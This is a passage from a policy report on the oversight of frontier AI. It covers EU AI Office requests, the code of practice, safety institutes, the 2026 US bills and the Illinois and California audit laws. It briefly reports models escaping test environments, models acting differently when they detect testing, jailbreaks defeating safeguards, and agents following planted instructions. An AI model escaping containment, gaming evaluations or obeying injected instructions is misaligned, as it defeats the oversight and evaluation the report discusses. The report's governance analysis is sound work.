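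The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were more complex than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, which the code's experts had asked for in 2025.

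The summer's attacts became the code's main test. The code requires a provider to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. California's law has no such category, so the state received no mandatory report. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. But the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. Both accounts could be true if the notice came after the post.

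On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers needed to get their advanced models under control and reminded them that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Virkkunen said that in those requests the office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The code has detailed measures on all three, so the office could compare a signatory's answers with the signatory's commitments.

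Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could start in December or January. As of 6 December, it had not opened either investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may not have the power to punish these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing when their models escaped. Several lawyers think this exemption covers the attacks. However, Article 55 refers to risks that may stem from a model's "development", and people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports that reading, because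 signatories agree to manage risk during development and both before and after release. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so a court would have to decide from the statute. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can't fine it for incidents that predate the Commission's power to issue fines.

### Arguments for and against the code

The most common criticism is that the companies helped to write their own duties. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that industry self-regulation and the discretion it leaves to providers could weaken the limits on AI agents. Providers had their own workshops, an advantage that smaller organisations lacked. But independent experts controlled the text and kept some things the industry disliked. A provider must normally bring in independent external evaluators for its most advanced models or justify not doing so, whereas California's SB 53 only requires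 large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators and how much those evaluators were involved. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the companies didn't get everything they wanted. The drafting was more open than the standards process. The code lists its drafters on the title page, while the Commission couldn't tell the European Ombudsman which companies employed the people writing its AI standards.

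A stronger objection is that the code's wording is loose. It relies on terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". It defines "state of the art" as going beyond "best practice", which is whatever providers of these models accept as best. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could set very different limits and both comply.

Other parts are precise. A provider must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it must normally update its report on its most capable models every six months. Its security must account for attackers about as capable as ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and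 secure their models. The Act itself contains none of this detail, which the experts produced in about nine months.

The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to object to the code, while the experts were working on the final version. Nobody has traced a specific change to the letter, and the Commission published the code anyway. Still, a voluntary code is more exposed to this kind of pressure than a statute, because its drafters have to consider which companies will refuse to sign.

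### The code and the five tests

The rules are fairly clear about which of the most advanced models they cover, since a company can calculate its training compute. They are much less clear about when the duties start to apply to a model still in testing, which is the stage when the first serious incidents happened.

The code makes compliance with the duty far easier to check than the Act alone does. An inspector can verify deadlines, samples and who holds which job, but not whether a company's own risk limits are strict enough.

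The AI Office has strong legal powers, but only 40 of its 140 staff work on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The code's experts had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The code's greatest strength should be that experts can revise it without a vote in Parliament. The drafters asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. The safety chapter doesn't appear to have changed since July 2025, even after the summer's attacks. The Commission has so far preferred to explain the existing text, which is quicker but can't add a duty that the experts left out.

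The legal duties have been in force since August 2025, but no court has ruled on them. A company that abandoned the code would still have to meet those duties in some other way.

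## AI safety institutes and private auditors

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to test a company's models as well as read its documents. Few legislatures can call on anyone to test models. When the Office of Technology Assessment studied lie detectors, it reviewed other people's experiments and found only four on screening. For a new AI model, the only experiments may be the developer's own, and they go out of date when the developer replaces the model a few months later. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can run new experiments. Several laws and bills of 2026 would instead leave much of the checking to private auditors paid by the developers.

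### What a test can tell a legislature

In late 2024, British and American government testers examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The British team gave the model hacking tasks graded by the skill a person would need to solve them. The model solved 90% of the tasks suited to a technically minded non-expert. It solved 36% of those suited to a cybersecurity apprentice, compared with 29% for the best older model. The testers also found that publicly known tricks routinely got past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests.

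A written study could have shown legislators that models were getting better at hacking, but the test also measured how skilled the models were and how fast they were improving, and it produced a finding about a particular safeguard. Drafters need this sort of information to write rules that depend on what a model can do. Without it, they have to use a rough substitute such as training compute.

Test results are lower limits on what a model can do. Testers who get a model to break into a system have shown that it has that ability, but if they don't manage it, somebody with more time or better tools still might. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A statute that relies on tests should therefore put less weight on a pass than on a failure, for example by requiring further tests after release.

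### The British, American and European bodies

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US Commerce Department created its own institute within NIST, the federal standards agency, under President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute continued after the order ended, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body was created by statute, so they test companies' models before release by agreement. The EU's AI Office gets its powers from the AI Act.

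| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Government decision | Government decision | AI Act |
| Access to unreleased models | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Depends on whether the Act reaches models still in testing |
| Access to released models | Public access, or more if the company agrees | The same | Can demand it, including access to source code |
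| Staff or budget | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | 140 staff, 40 of them on safety |
| Pay | Exempt from the usual civil service limits | Generally federal scales | Generally EU scales |
| Power to compel | None | None | Can demand documents, restrict sales and fine |

Britain has tried hardest to recruit. Transformer reports that the institute was exempted from the usual pay limits to attract top talent. The department also runs fellowships that bring people from industry into government for a year. Even with the exemption, the research posts the institute advertised in 2025 paid only up to about £145,000, close to the $195,200 ceiling on ordinary American federal salaries that year. AI companies can offer several times as much, so the institute also has to attract people with the work itself, including early access to models that few outsiders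 see.

The AI Office has strong powers but fewer than half of the 100 safety staff called for by the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that effective supervision of AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. The Act's scientific panel should help, but its members have other jobs, so they can't replace engineers who spend six weeks trying to make a model misbehave.

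A testing body can get security flaws fixed without legal powers. In 2025, CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them with other techniques to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. Companies have good reason to welcome testers who find such flaws free of charge and report them to the company first.

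Cooperation gets harder when the findings could hurt the company. A developer that controls access can decide which model the testers see, for how long and with which safeguards switched on. Testers who rely on agreements can only repeat their requests, whereas after the attack on Hugging Face the AI Office could follow up the companies' voluntary documents with formal requests backed by fines.

### From a test result to a rule

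CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, shows how hard it can be to trace a test's effect on law. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 had asked CAISI to examine Chinese models. CAISI downloaded three of DeepSeek's models and compared them with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

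CAISI published the report at the end of September 2025. Texas and New York had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, and two members of Congress had introduced a bill in February to do the same for federal agencies. The report therefore can't have prompted those measures, but it gave their supporters a government source to quote.

The DeepSeek bans were mainly a response to fears that the company's app would send users' data to China. CAISI ran the models on its own systems, so its results couldn't show what the app did with data. The results would be much more useful for a rule on which models a federal contractor may build into its software, because a contractor who downloads the weights avoids the data problem but still gets a model with weak safeguards.

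A testing body probably has more influence on law if the statute specifies in advance which results trigger a report, a review or a halt, because nobody then has to persuade a committee that the results matter. Several federal bills of 2026 are built this way.

### Evaluators in the 2026 federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, the bill would establish CAISI in statute, move it out of NIST and authorise $100 million a year for it. That is ten times what Congress allowed for 2024. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, so CAISI would have a stronger legal footing but no particular independence from the administration.

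Under the draft, CAISI would license private firms, called independent verification organisations, to audit the largest developers twice a year, rather than become the main tester of American models itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the federal testing programme as voluntary. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accurately describes the draft as a bill about visibility rather than control. In return for these federal rules, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws specifically on the development of AI models.

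On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, only seven weeks after the draft, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what that version would do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the rules for them. The bill sorts developers of models above 10^26 operations by money:

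- A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It needs a yearly audit of whether it complies with the Act's transparency rules.
- A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also keep a licensed verifier that assesses its safety continuously and can see unredacted records at any time.

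The spending test covers some companies that fall below SB 53's revenue threshold, such as a start-up that has spent $3 billion and earned $60 million. A start-up that spent as much but earned $40 million would still avoid the heavier duties.

A verifier that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A private firm's technical judgement could therefore lead directly to a binding order, but an official would decide whether to issue it.

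The everyday standard is much less satisfactory. The verifier must judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. That is ten expected deaths a year. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so the expected loss is about $130 million a year. A model that brings in several billion dollars a year passes easily, although many voters would be appalled by the risk. A verifier who gives extra weight to catastrophes could fail the same model. The bill leaves that political choice to a contractor. It sets deadlines for three sets of regulations, but none is specifically about this standard.

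In September, Senator Adam Schiff described himself as "far from an expert" after four years of learning from companies and researchers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring truly independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The same article describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside the companies. This is probably the proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), since both date from the same period and have one Republican backer.

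Anthropic also circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private firms, plus voluntary federal tests | Mainly about disclosure |
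| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Licensed private firms | After the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluations under a new Commerce Department regulator | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | When it is dangerous, with possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators who need no licence | After showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |

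The main difference among the three proposals is who has to prove what, and when. Under Schiff's bill, a developer can't release a model until the government is satisfied. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue an order first and defend it afterwards. Anthropic's version would require officials to convince a judge before acting. Without licensing for evaluators, the judge would have no easy way to tell a competent evaluator from one that goes easy on developers.

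An approval requirement also depends most on public expertise. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), comments by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology on a blueprint for federal rules, points out that such a requirement is binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. An agency that falls behind can delay useful products or approve models without proper review, and companies and politicians would press it to approve them.

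Evaluators inside the companies would see more than visiting evaluators, including models that never reach the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already posts resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and it rotates them so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need similar safeguards, and the government would have to persuade them to work beside much better-paid company staff who could offer them a job. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

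None of these proposals was law on 4 December. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Transformer reports that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws but sets no binding federal safety standards. If that version passed, state audit rules would matter more.

### Illinois's yearly audit

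Illinois has the first state law that requires independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law copies SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds and its narrow list of reportable incidents.

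The Illinois General Assembly's website has the engrossed version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. This version answers the main questions about the auditors.

Nobody approves the auditors, and the state does not license or register them. The developer picks a firm, which must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An attorney general who thinks a firm is incompetent would presumably have to argue that the developer never had a proper audit.

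The developer pays. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor certifies whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and disclosure. This certifies that a company kept its promises, not that its models are safe. The report must describe any material departures, assess the company's internal controls and explain the method, and the lead auditor must sign it. If a company promises in its framework to test a new model's hacking ability before staff use it internally, the auditor can ask for the test's results, its date and the name of the person who approved the model for internal use. If the company promises only to "consider appropriate testing", the auditor has much less to check.

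The bill covers incident reporting in a separate section, so the auditor has no direct duty to check whether a developer reported everything it should have. The auditor can still look at how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework has to cover that.

The access rules are fairly strong. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. However, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for documents that would interest a foreign intelligence service, but they make it harder for the auditor to prove later what he saw.

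The state receives less information than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, so enforcement officials could learn that an auditor found a problem without being able to read what it was. The developer must at least describe and justify each type of redaction, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted.

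Publication fixes a problem with New York City's bias audits, where some employers paid for an audit and then didn't post it on their websites. A frontier developer in Illinois can't legally hide a bad report, but it can still choose an auditor who is unlikely to write one.

In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Every company covered has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of that. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day. The Illinois penalties apply only to developers, so the attorney general cannot fine an auditor under the Illinois Act for signing a careless report, though other law may apply.

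The emergency management agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the law. This is a better start than Colorado's 0.4 of a full-time position because the budget can grow with the workload.

Annual audits may be too rare. Developers release several models in a year, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that intermittent oversight doesn't equip regulators to supervise AI agents or step in when necessary. By the time an Illinois auditor reviewed an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the developer might have retired the models involved. The law partly makes up for this by requiring developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

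### California's SB 813

Illinois requires an audit but doesn't check the auditors. California will check auditors, but audits there are voluntary.

The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by its model if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Companies would certainly have wanted the certificate, but victims would have borne the losses from certifiers' mistakes, and certifiers would have competed for customers who mainly wanted protection from lawsuits. A later version, analysed by the California Assembly, replaced this scheme with a state commission that would publish minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply.

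SB 813, as signed by Governor Newsom on 9 September 2026, includes neither the immunity nor the commission. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in its press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site, has a copy of the enacted text, *SB 813* (2026).

The Government Operations Agency, an existing state department, will approve the verifiers. By 1 January 2028 it must write criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending or removing them. The grounds for suspension or removal include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. The companies being assessed may pay a verifier "at reasonable market rates", and as in Illinois the payment can't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the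 legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

What a verifier certifies is less clear, because applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. One firm might test whether a model helps people make weapons, and another might review a company's procedures without testing the model. The agency will have to judge whether each method is sound. That requires the technical capacity that auditors are supposed to supply, and the law provides for it mainly through working groups. These must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, presumably so that no single company can shape the standards to suit itself.

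No developer has to hire a verifier, and failing to follow one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. In a lawsuit, having had an audit is relevant but not conclusive. This compromise gives a careful company some benefit from an audit without blocking injured people's claims. Because audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can choose not to have an audit.

McNerney says the law codifies one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, which is partly true. The panel behind SB 53 called outside assessment essential, but the legislature removed it from that bill, and the new law makes it optional.

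Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the bill requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing covered audits, which check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The software trade association BSA thought SB 813 was premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI and had not decided which uses need independent assessment.

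BSA has a point about the order of events, but Illinois has since provided a reason to prepare. The first Illinois audits can start the day California's criteria are due. A designation from California would be good evidence of the "demonstrated competence" Illinois asks for, so the two laws could work together, although neither legislature planned it. But developers that need an auditor in early 2028 will probably have chosen one before California designates any.

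### Who should pay the auditor

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for more than a century, which can make auditors reluctant to challenge them. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

A ban on fees that depend on results, as in Illinois and California, would not have helped much with Andersen's audits of Enron. Andersen's fee didn't depend on approving the accounts, and the danger was that an unhappy client could switch auditors. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but an audit firm that specialised in frontier AI labs could depend far more on each client. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five such labs, so the firm might have two clients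 and risk half its income by annoying one.

Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. It also had independent directors choose the auditor, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor would check. The board's inspectors still found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023. The inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the finding shows why auditors need oversight too. Illinois has no such inspector. California's agency can remove a verifier, and the July FRONTIER Act would add licensing and a yearly GAO report on how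 independent the verifiers are from the AI industry.

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid them for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

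An AI version would probably work less well, because a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to recheck than a smoke reading. But a state could copy the payment arrangement fairly easily. Illinois, which will start to collect fees from developers in 2027, could add the cost of the audits to those fees and let the agency choose the auditor. This would remove the developer's main source of influence over the auditor.

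Supporters of private verification think that governments can't keep up by themselves. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, said in comments on the website Capitol Releases that he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Private firms can pay more than governments and recruit faster. But competition only improves audits if customers want accurate ones, and a company buying an audit because the law demands it may prefer one that is cheap and lenient. Verifiers would have more reason to be accurate if they had to compensate victims when they missed an obvious danger, but neither Illinois nor California requires this.

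Governments are short of AI experts, but evaluating frontier models would not take an enormous number of them. If five developers each released a major model every three months, there would be 20 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took ten specialists six weeks, the work would require about 26 full-time staff. At $500,000 a person, far above federal pay, they would cost $13 million a year, a small part of the $100 million in the June draft. Testing minor updates and models in internal use would add to the total, perhaps several times over. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore has a good case that, with so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch.

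Private auditors are better suited to high-volume, routine work, such as checking whether hundreds of employers keep proper records of their hiring software. For frontier models, the auditors would have to come from the same small group of people as the government's testers, and many of them would have worked for the companies they audit. Moving this work to private firms lets these people earn more but doesn't increase their number, and it leaves the government with fewer staff who can judge the quality of an audit report.
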